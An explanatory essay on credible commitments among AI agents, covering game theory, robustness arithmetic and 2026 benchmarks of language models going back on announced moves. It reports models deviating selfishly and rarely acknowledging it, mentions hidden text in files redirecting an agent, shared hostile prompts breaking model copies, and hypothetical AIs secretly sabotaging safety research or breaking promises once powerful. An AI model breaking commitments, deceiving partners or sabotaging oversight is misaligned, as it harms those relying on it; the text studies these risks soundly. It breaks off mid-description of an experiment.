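# Cooperation and commitment among AI agents: why trust in long-term commitments depends on robustness

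## What a commitment is and why cooperation needs one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts on its own, usually for a person or an organisation. Economists call that person or organisation the agent's principal. For example, a firm is the principal of a program that compares suppliers, negotiates the price and places the order for it. Once many firms and people use agents, the agents start to deal with one another. A purchasing agent negotiates with a sales agent, or one driverless car has to get past another in a narrow street. Each agent acts for a different principal, so the agents have the same mix of common and opposed interests as their principals. A buyer and a seller both want a sale but disagree about the price.

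Even if each agent does what its own principal wants, the agents may not cooperate with each other. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish the "vertical" problem of coordination between a human and a machine from the "horizontal" problem of coordination between several principals whose preferences all count. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that agents aligned with different actors can still come into conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

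Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Game theorists call any such situation a game, and a mixed-motive game is one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a mixed-motive game, a player cooperates by taking the action that serves the group and defects by taking the action that serves itself but harms the group.

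### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the best-known mixed-motive game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can sustain cooperation. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
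|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other gains 2. If the second player cooperates, the first gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, whatever the first player believes about the second, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for the second player, so both defect and get 1 point each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

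That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could defect alone and go from 2 points to 3.

Talking beforehand does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players already know all the payoffs, so they have no misunderstanding to clear up, and a player who has announced "I will cooperate" still earns a point more by defecting. The other player can work this out too. Economists call such announcements, which bind nobody and do not change the payoffs, cheap talk. Cheap talk can work in games where a player who is believed gains nothing by breaking their word. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 point each if both go after the stag, a hunter who goes after it alone loses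 1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. A hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag, because the partner will now hunt it as well.

Current language models play the dilemma much as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, in this game and three other one-shot dilemmas. With nothing to support cooperation, every model except GPT-4o defected consistently, usually 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices, except in a common-pool game, where it withheld its contribution about 80% of the time. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, so defecting was the correct response, and the result is not evidence of how the models would act under a less selfish instruction. It is relevant to an agent whose principal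 cares only about their own gain.

### A promise that nobody can rely on

The trust game makes it easier to see what a promise lacks, because only one player is tempted to defect, whereas both are in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first player, an investor, decides whether to hand over some money. The second would use the money to earn returns and decides whether to share them. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, both players choose at once.

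| | Second player cooperates (shares) | Second player defects (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates (invests)** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **First player defects (does not invest)** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The second player earns more by defecting whatever the first player does (20 points against 10 if the first player invests, 4 against 2 if not). The first player has no dominant action, because investing earns more if the second player shares (10 against 6) but less if the second player keeps everything (0 against 4). The first player therefore has to work out what the second player will do. Expecting the second player to keep everything, the first player does not invest, and both get 4 points when they could have had 10.

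Now suppose the second player makes a promise, meaning a statement of what it will do: "If you invest, I will share." The promise doesn't change the numbers in the table. Once the money has arrived, keeping it is still worth 10 points more to the second player than sharing it, so an investor who understands the table will not invest.

Suppose instead that the second player first deposits 11 points with a third party, who will keep them if the second player defects. Keeping the returns now leaves the second player with 20 − 11 = 9 points, while sharing them leaves 10. The second player therefore prefers to share, and the first player, who can see this, does better by investing. The second player gets the full deposit back, and each player ends up 6 points better off than without it. A deposit of 9 points would have been too small, because defecting on an investor would still have brought in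 11. The commitment also has to come from the second player, because if only the first player were committed to investing, the second player would keep the returns and the first player would end up with nothing.

Oddly, the second player gains by making one of its own options worse, because it ended up with 4 points as long as it was able to take 20.

### Gaining by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling, who made this idea central to the study of conflict, first treated it as a tactic for hard bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote, "The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In a short memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where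 he continually saw it confirmed.

His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price is above $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth. The seller can see that the buyer will walk away from any higher price, and can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

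The bet works only if the seller knows about it. A buyer who bets in secret limits his own options and gains nothing from the seller. Schelling observed that the seller can try to undo even a visible bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. So whether a commitment holds can depend on who else the other side can approach and what that person stands to gain.

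In the house sale, what the buyer wins the seller loses. Schelling also saw that binding one party can help both, as in the trust game. One of his examples is the right to be sued, which legal textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to, or sign a contract with, a firm that no court could touch. Another example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to let the prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to talk, and both would be better off if the oath could hold, but once free the prisoner has every reason to go to the police. The two may find no way to make the oath binding.

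### Promise, commitment, threat, prediction

Hammond and colleagues define commitment in a way that covers all these cases. An actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe the actor will follow through. They can believe this for bad reasons, so anyone relying on a commitment also needs good grounds for the belief.

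A single case shows how these terms differ from their neighbours. A clinic lets another firm's AI agent analyse its patient records.

- **Promise.** The agent states that it will delete the records when it has finished.
- **Commitment.** The firm runs the agent on a machine that wipes its storage at the end of the job, and nobody at the firm can stop the wipe.
- **Credible commitment.** The clinic's engineers have inspected the machine, and the clinic believes for that reason that the records will be gone.
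- **Threat.** The agent states that it will publish the records unless the clinic pays.
- **Prediction.** The agent has said nothing, but the clinic expects it to delete the records because storing them costs money and brings the firm no benefit.

Hammond and colleagues give an example similar to the wiping machine. They suggest that AI systems may be better than people at credibly committing to erase private information, since a person cannot forget at will and may leak it years later.

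Others can predict what an agent will do from its incentives or habits, without the agent doing anything. If those incentives already favour cooperation, a prediction may be all a partner needs. A commitment is worth making when the partner would otherwise expect the agent not to cooperate, as the investor in the trust game would expect of the trustee.

Threats need binding for the same reason that promises do. Schelling separated them from mere notice of one's incentives. A shop that says it will cut its prices if its rival does may only be describing what would suit it anyway. A union that says it will call a costly strike over a few cents an hour is announcing something that it would rather not do, and the employer will doubt it unless the union has somehow tied its hands. One difference matters for everything that has to last. A threat that works never has to be carried out, because the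 other side has given way. A promise that works does have to be carried out, and at an awkward moment: the partner has already cooperated, the benefit is in hand, and only the cost remains. (The same power to bind serves extortion as readily as trade.)

### Kinds of commitment and ways to make one

A commitment device is anything that makes a promise binding. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change what an agent gains or loses by an action, from "hard" ones, which remove the action altogether. The deposit in the trust game is a soft device, and burning the boats so that an army cannot retreat is a hard one.

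They also sort commitments by how many parties must consent and whether the commitment depends on anything. A unilateral commitment needs only the consent of the agent making it, while a multilateral one takes effect when several parties agree. An unconditional commitment fixes an action whatever happens, while a conditional one ties the action to what others do or to some event. The simplest kind is unilateral and unconditional, such as a large firm's decision to build its products to one technical standard, which changes what everyone else expects. A legal contract under which one side pays if the other delivers is multilateral and conditional.

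The second distinction decides whether a commitment can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player commits unconditionally to cooperate, the other defects and collects 3 points. If the first player can instead commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other has to choose between 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 point for mutual defection, so it cooperates. The first player would meet defection with defection anyway, so the commitment only needs to bind it to meet cooperation with cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues observe that one party acting alone can seldom construct a conditional commitment, probably because it means binding oneself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. The player in the dilemma also needs a way to make its move depend on one that the other makes at the same time.

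Several conditional commitments can have the same effect as a joint one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits to giving all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. No state risks acting alone, and once enough have joined, all the participating states are bound.

An agent can make some commitments by itself, for example by moving first or destroying an option. Dafoe and colleagues also describe four kinds of commitment device that depend on a social arrangement, and each could bind the second player in the trust game.

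| Device | How it binds | In the trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The agent's good name serves as collateral, which it loses by cheating | Future investors learn that the second player kept the money, and stay away |
| Delegation | A trusted third party or central authority makes the decision | The third party receives the returns and divides them |
| Contract | The parties agree on terms that an authority enforces | A court orders the second player to pay damages of more than 10 points |
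| Hardware and cryptography | Machinery carries out the terms without a central authority | A program releases each side's share automatically |

The last row covers trusted hardware, which is chips designed so that others can rely on what they run, and "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The same technology can also supply evidence. For example, tamper-proof recordings from a driverless car's sensors could settle who caused an accident. Reputation, unlike the other three, works only if somebody will deal with the agent again or hear about what it did.

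An AI agent can itself be a commitment device. Schelling noticed that a negotiator gains by sending a representative whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side knows this. Hammond and colleagues see software agents as such representatives, carrying out actions on conditions too complex to write fully into an ordinary contract. This works only if the other side is confident that the agent's instructions are hard to change and that the agent will follow them when the time comes.

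That confidence is harder to have about the distant future. The players in both tables choose once, whereas a supply agreement or a treaty runs for years, through circumstances that neither side foresaw. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's rising power was a major contributor to the First World War. They add that Russia might have averted the war by credibly committing not to expand its influence, but it had no way to do so. Two AI agents that mean to work together over a long period face a smaller version of the same problem, because each needs good grounds to rely on the other throughout.

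## Why a long-term commitment is only as good as the agent's robustness

The robustness of a commitment is how likely the agent is to keep it under conditions that nobody foresaw when the agent made it, including attempts to break it. A supply agreement that runs for five years will meet plenty of such conditions. Prices move, one firm replaces its agent's model with a newer one, and somebody may try to trick the agent into shipping goods to the wrong address. The supplier's agent may have promised in all sincerity, yet its sincerity on the first day tells the buyer little about what it will do on the thousandth. The argument for that claim has four premises:

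1. A partner should rely on a commitment only if the chance that the agent keeps it is above some threshold.
2. A long commitment has to survive many occasions on which it could fail.
3. It can fail because the agent is unwilling to keep it, because the agent is unable to, or because something has changed or manipulated the agent.
4. Good intentions at the time of the promise rule out only unwillingness, and only for as long as the intentions last.

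If all four hold, a partner who knows only that an agent means well does not know enough to rely on it for long.

### The threshold

In the trust game, investing earns 10 points if the trustee shares and 0 otherwise, while holding back earns 6 if the trustee shares and 4 otherwise. If the trustee shares with probability p, investing earns 10p on average and holding back earns 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p. Investing is better when 10p > 4 + 2p, or when p is above 0.5.

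The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the partner gains G by relying on a promise that the agent keeps, and loses L by relying on one that the agent breaks, both compared with not relying on it, then relying on the agent is better on average when pG > (1 − p)L. The threshold is therefore L / (G + L). In the trust game G and L are both 4, so the threshold is 0.5. For a clinic that saves $10,000 by letting an outside agent analyse its patient records, and that would lose $990,000 if the records leaked, the threshold is 0.99. If the possible loss is only a tenth of the possible gain, the threshold drops to about 0.09, so it can make sense to rely on an agent that usually breaks its word.

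So a threshold always exists, but it can be very low. Kuipers (2022) adopts a definition of trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of another, and L measures how much vulnerability the partner accepts. The calculation also assumes that the partner cares only about the average result, so a partner that a single loss would bankrupt should set a higher threshold.

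### Many occasions to fail

A step is any occasion on which a commitment could fail, such as a delivery under a supply agreement or a request to an agent that has promised to keep a secret. If every step carries the same risk r of failure, and the steps are independent, the chance that the commitment survives n steps is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a 1% risk, the chance is 50.5% after 68 steps and falls below one half at step 69. With a 0.1% risk, it falls below one half at step 693. The table gives the number of steps for which the chance of survival stays at or above three different thresholds.

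| Risk per step | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

An agent that makes one delivery a day with a 1% risk of failure each time has less than a 3% chance of getting through a year without a failure. The 1% figure is hypothetical, but the arithmetic shows why a failure rate that would be excellent for a single transaction can be far too high for a standing arrangement.

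Multiplying the daily chances of success can overstate the risk, though. An investor who decides afresh each day and stops at the first betrayal faces a 99% chance of success every time, so they should keep going and can expect about 99 good days before a bad one. The chance of lasting the whole term matters when the partner has to expose everything at the start, when the reward comes only at the end, or when one failure undoes the rest, as when an agent leaks medical records it had kept private until then.

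Recovering from mistakes is as much a part of robustness as avoiding them, because a mistake doesn't have to end the commitment. If the agent or its partner catches and fixes nine in ten mistakes before they do harm, a 1% risk per step falls to 0.1%, and the commitment lasts 692 steps instead of 68.

There is some evidence that AI agents fail in roughly this way on long tasks. The research organisation METR had estimated how the success of AI agents falls as tasks get longer, measuring length by the time a human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute fits METR's results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. On this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing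 both Monday's and Tuesday's. The length of task that an agent completes 90% of the time is about a seventh of its half-life, and for 99% it is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, completed 59-minute tasks half the time but only 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, which is close to the one-third ratio that the model predicts. These are failures at software and research tasks, not broken promises, but an agent that commits to deliver something also has to get the work done.

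In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. He accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter and found that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. If so, an agent that has got through the early stages of a long commitment would be less likely to fail in the later ones. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show whether the risk falls within each task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an agent tends to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks still under way look safer even if the risk within each one never falls.

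Suppose that half the agents in a market have a 0.1% risk of breaking a commitment at each step, and the other half have a 1.9% risk. The average risk is 1%, but after 500 steps about 30% of the agents' commitments are still intact, compared with 0.7% if every agent had a risk of exactly 1%. The high-risk agents have dropped out, but no individual agent has become more reliable. A partner choosing one agent therefore needs to know which half it comes from.

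Zhao proposes running each task more than once, because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. Applied to METR's data, this method gave evidence against a steady or falling risk for five leading models, but in a newer release of the data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The method also rests on assumptions that researchers cannot test with the data. For now, nobody can safely predict how an agent will do over a thousand steps from how it did over ten.

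### Unwilling, unable or changed

The clinic's outside agent has promised to delete the patient records when it finishes. By then it may be unwilling, because a buyer has offered its principal a lot of money for them. It may be unable, because the instruction is no longer in its working memory or the deletion tool misses a backup copy. Or the agent may have changed, because its developer has replaced its model with one that gives the promise less weight, or because text hidden in one of the files has led it to send the records elsewhere.

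Research on trust between people uses a similar list. Kuipers cites an influential model in which a person seems trustworthy if they have ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability corresponds to being able to keep the promise, and benevolence and integrity to being willing. The list has no separate entry for the risk that someone else suddenly replaces a partner's character, presumably because this seldom happens to people, but it happens to AI agents whenever their developer updates the underlying AI model.

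Now suppose that a 1% risk per step consists of 0.2% from unwillingness and 0.8% from everything else. An agent whose intentions never waver then stays above the 0.5 threshold for 86 steps instead of 68, which is not enough to turn a short commitment into a long one. These proportions are invented, and good intentions would matter much more if unwillingness accounted for most of the risk.

An agent with good intentions might also take precautions, such as keeping a written record of its commitments, turning down work it cannot finish, and letting others inspect it. Good intentions can reduce the other risks too, so the fourth premise is slightly too strong. But they cannot give the agent a skill it lacks or protect it from a trick it does not recognise.

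Intentions also have to last. *Being a Robust Agent*, an essay of advice for people, treats a person's future self as another party they have to bargain with. Bargaining with oneself or with others is easier for people whose preferences stay the same or at least change predictably. People who make long-term plans but want to be free to abandon them at any moment will annoy those they planned with.

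One way to avoid depending on the agent's robustness is to have something else enforce the commitment. If the clinic's records sit on a machine that wipes itself at the end of the job, and the agent cannot copy them elsewhere, it makes no difference whether the agent forgets, changes its mind or is tricked. The clinic then depends on the machine's robustness instead. The agent's robustness still matters for whatever the machine leaves to the agent, which is usually a great deal in a long collaboration with many unforeseen situations.

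### Attackers and copies

Unlike an accident, an attack can be retried and timed for when success would be most valuable to the attacker. If each attempt to subvert an agent has a 2% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the agent withstands 100 of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. That chance falls below one half at the 35th attempt.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of breaking an agent's commitment, the agent has about a 13% chance of holding through 100 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. Attacks are seldom quite independent, because the outcome of one attempt usually helps predict the next. If the attacker sends the same message 100 times to a model that responds in nearly the same way each time, a message that fails once will keep failing, and the agent's chance of holding is close to 98%. An attacker who studies each failure and adapts can raise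 the 2% as the attempts go on, which lowers the agent's chance of holding below 13%.

Copies of one model change the result in a different way. Suppose that 100 firms each run an agent, and that each agent meets one attack with a 2% chance of success. If the agents are independent, two of them will fail on average, and the chance that all 100 fail is practically zero. If they are copies, and a trick that works on one works on all, there is a 98% chance that none of them fails and a 2% chance that they all do. The average number of failures is two in both cases. Whether the copies make things worse depends on what the partner needs:

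- A buyer who needs ten agents in a chain to keep their commitments, one after another, does better with copies. The chance that all ten hold is 98%, against 82% for independent agents.
- A buyer who keeps a second supplier in case the first fails does far worse. The chance that both fail is 2% with copies and 0.04% with independent agents, a fiftyfold difference.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the second danger monoculture collapse, in which a single hostile prompt or unusual situation causes every agent that uses the same base model to fail.

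Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each pair's errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes more often when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It is reasonable to guess that models which misjudge the same questions will also fall for some of the same tricks, but these studies looked at wrong answers and did not test this.

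*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models how shared failures affect a fleet of AI agents. Mistakes by independent agents tend to average out as the fleet grows. But if all the agents run on one model, the average loss in the worst cases stays above a certain floor, however many agents are added. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the remedy is to limit dependence on any single model beforehand.

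### Incentives, insurance and fallible people

A commitment needs a robust agent even when keeping it is in the agent's interest. An agent that will lose its deposit, or years of future trade that it values enough, has good reason to do as it promised. The 11-point deposit in the trust game makes a trustee prefer to share, but it has no effect on a trustee that has lost track of the agreement, or on a hijacker who now controls the trustee and doesn't care who loses the deposit.

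Incentives can also stop working when circumstances change. Suppose the returns turn out to be 40 points instead of 20. The trustee now gets 20 by sharing and 29 by keeping everything and forfeiting the deposit, so the deposit no longer deters it. Incentives can still influence the principal. A firm that forfeits the deposit whenever its agent fails, for whatever reason, will want to pay for a more reliable agent.

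Partners can also tolerate some failure if the losses are small, because small losses lower the threshold, as the formula shows. Insurance is valuable to partners who cannot bear a loss, but it doesn't lower the threshold. An insurer that expects the trustee to break its promise 10% of the time, and pays the investor 10 points after each break, has to charge at least 1 point. With a 1-point premium, the investor gets 9 points whatever happens, which is also its average without insurance, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

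A deposit that goes to the cheated investor lowers the threshold, since the trustee bears the loss. But the deposit has to exceed 10 points to deter cheating, so the investor would end up better off if the trustee cheated than if it kept its promise, and might be tempted to provoke the cheating.

Insurers also depend on failures happening separately. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a single upstream failure. He also co-wrote a report with AIUC on a hypothetical severe AI event that causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes this as a scenario,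 not a forecast.

Even a single failure is hard to price. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that insurers have little claims history to work from. Many policies are written for losses that begin with a security event such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss by using access that its owner gave it. An insurer that cannot estimate how robust an agent is cannot tell what to charge for covering the agent's commitments.

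The strongest objection is that people rely on fallible partners all the time. This is true, and AI agents do not have to be perfect either. A new employee will probably forget something in the first month, but employers still hire new people.

Still, some of what makes human fallibility bearable may be missing between AI agents. People's errors are less alike, so a colleague will often catch what one of them misses. People may also be better at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, humans had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours. If the risk of failure were constant over time, their success rate would be about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Ord thought better recovery might explain the difference, but warned that the figures mix people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

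People also understand one another to some extent from their own experience of being human. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that all humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted to social life. AI systems trained by different methods may lack this common ground, and so may find it harder to convince each other than people do, even if they are more capable in other respects. The remedy is to measure and improve how agents fail, so that their partners can judge the risk as they would with a human colleague.

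### A promise with nothing left to gain

An agent's willingness to keep a commitment is tested hardest once it has received everything the other side can give. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player who defects in the last round faces no retaliation. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to a bargain between humanity and an AI that people can still shut down. People let the AI grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than they are, and in return it promises to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future that people would find wonderful. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that people should refuse.

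One argument starts with why humans keep promises to people who can do nothing more for them. A good reputation is useful, but its benefits lie far in the future, and genes that made people keep their word only when it benefited them were hard to evolve. A general distaste for lying and cheating evolved more easily. On this view, honour is a by-product of how evolution worked on one species, and gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI by adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time, is unlikely to produce it. Even human honour has often failed when one side became much stronger, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

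Without honour, the AI would need a practical reason to keep its promise, and nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it. A binding commitment would not help either, because people could not tell a real one from a lie or an honest mistake. The AI that makes the promise and the superintelligence that must keep it have been compared to a four-year-old and the adult the child becomes, since few adults feel bound by what they promised at four.

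The evolutionary part of this argument is weaker than the rest. Evolution gave humans a sense of honour, but that does not show that nothing else can produce one. The writers say that evolution found a blunt rule against cheating more easily than a rule for cheating only when it is safe, and the same could hold for gradient descent if the training penalises broken promises. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes that AI models also pick up behavioural tendencies from descriptions of AI in their training text, with the worry that stories of treacherous AI make treachery more likely. If so, text about AI that keeps its word might help. The writers' answer is that training on kept promises would probably instil a preference that only resembles promise-keeping, and that the difference would show once the AI became powerful enough to pursue what it really prefers.

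The best reply is *Honorable AI*, a note on the forum LessWrong. It suggests that it may be easier to make or identify an honourable AI, one that would keep its promises even in extreme situations, than an honourable human. Its plan still requires people to detect whether the AI is lying about the deal. So both sides agree that an AI's word is worthless to someone who can't tell whether it is true, but they disagree about how hard it is to tell. Nobody has settled that question for a superintelligence.

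The gap is narrower for the agents that trade with one another today. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if they were trained to talk like honourable people, but expects this to break down as they become far more capable. A firm that upgrades its purchasing agent mid-contract takes a small step in that direction. The partner trusted the old model, and even if that model was honourable, the new one may not keep to the contract.

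Another approach is to arrange the deal so that the AI still has something to gain. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* discusses a scheme in which an AI works safely for a fixed term, say from 2026 to 2028, and people pay it later if they can verify that it complied. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of a retired AI that reveals how its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. The developers could use that evidence immediately, without relying on what the AI does years later. The AI need not have an inner life for this to work. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that the AI only has to act as if it could make deals.

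But here the AI is the investor, and people are the trustee, who already has the benefit. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that an AI that doubts whether people will pay needs better terms to make up for the risk. An AI that puts the chance of payment at 50% would need to be offered twice what it would accept from someone certain to pay.

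## Whether AI agents keep the promises they make

A partner deciding whether to rely on an agent could start with how often similar agents have kept their promises. Researchers published three sets of measurements of this in 2026. Two come from games in which a language model can keep its word but often earns more by breaking it. The third comes from requests to an assistant, such as "remind me tomorrow", that the assistant may be unable to carry out.

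### Announcements that the experimenters wrote

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games. In each game, the players announce a move, see the others' announcements, and then choose their actual move in private. There is no penalty for going back on an announcement.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0. The others get 1 if somebody volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
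| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, the expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. The diners split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go, and −5 otherwise. Staying pays 0 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Each keeps its catch, unless the total exceeds 3 per player. Then the lake collapses and all get 0 |
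| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens out of 5 | The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice one's own |

Shi and colleagues tested one model at a time, without real partners. They told the model which move it had announced and what the other players had announced, instructed it to maximise its own payout, and asked for its actual move and a brief reason. They wrote the announcements themselves so that every model would face the same temptations. They covered groups of three, four and five players, which made 756 scenarios per model, and took the most common of five answers in each.

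On average, the models deviated from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers sort these deviations by their effect on the player and on the group, assuming everyone else does what they announced. Most of these types are easy to see in the lake example, where three players can catch nine fish in total before the lake collapses.

- **Win-win.** The player gains and the group is no worse off. The other two have announced 4 fish each and the player has announced 2, so the lake would collapse. The player catches 1 instead, which saves the lake and earns 1 point.
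- **Altruistic.** The group gains and the player does not. In the same situation, the player catches nothing. The lake survives, but the player gets 0, as it would have done anyway.
- **Sabotaging.** Neither the player nor the group gains. All three have announced 3 fish, and the player catches 4. The lake collapses and everybody gets 0.
- **Selfish.** The player gains at the group's expense. This cannot happen at the lake, because a player who causes a collapse loses its own catch too, but it can happen in the restaurant. One of three diners announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one. That diner enjoys the meal 5 points more and pays only 2 of the extra 6 on the bill, while each companion also pays 2 more.

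The table gives each kind as a percentage of all scenarios, averaged over the three group sizes. The last column gives the percentage of each model's deviations in which its reasoning did not mention the announcement.

| Model | All deviations | Win-win | Selfish | Altruistic | Sabotaging | Announcement not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2 | 39 | 22 | 2 | 5 | 39 |
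| GPT-5-mini | 66.7 | 39 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 63.9 | 38 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9 | 26 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6 | 27 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 21 | 22 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5 | 34 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0 | 27 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 47 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 59 |

About half of all deviations were win-win, and a little over a quarter were selfish. These shares depend partly on which opportunities each game offers, so Shi and colleagues also calculated how often the models took each kind of opportunity when it was available. The models took 72.9% of the win-win opportunities and 38.4% of the selfish ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B both deviated in 56.6% of scenarios, but Qwen3-235B did so selfishly more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often hurt the group without gaining anything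 itself.

A model that ignored its own announcements would deviate from them in two thirds of scenarios over the six games. The scenarios cover every possible announcement equally often, so it would match its announcement by chance half the time in the games with two options and one time in six in the games with six. GPT-5-mini deviated in 66.7% of scenarios at every group size, the same as this chance rate. Most of the other models were not far below it, so the announcement seems to have had only a small influence on what they did.

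The exception is Qwen3-30B, which never departed from its announced contribution in the Public Goods game, although contributing less always gives a player a higher payoff. This may be because it is worse at finding the move with the highest payoff, not because it is loyal. It also gave the least consistent answers of the nine models and passed up the most win-win opportunities.

To find out whether the models acknowledged departing from their announcements, the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations on a five-point scale. In 50% of cases the reasoning did not mention the announcement, and in another 30% it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". Only 16% received one of the two highest scores, which were given for calling the move a lie or a broken promise, or for reasoning strategically about the announcements.

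Shi and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly by pursuing the payoff without reflection, and that safety training aimed at explicit deceptive reasoning might miss this. The first claim is plausible but hard to establish with this method, because a model may take account of an announcement without mentioning it. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and some developers filter the reasoning their models show. A few of the deviations may not reflect a decision by the model. In one example, Qwen3-30B reasoned that catching more than the announced 0 fish "would violate my promise" and concluded that 0 was best, yet its recorded move was 5.

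### Announcements that the models made themselves

A second experiment by the same group removes two of these weaknesses. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, gave the models real partners and let them write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent writes a private plan, stating the move it intends to make and what it will announce.
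2. The agents announce their moves in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent reads all the announcements and chooses its actual move.

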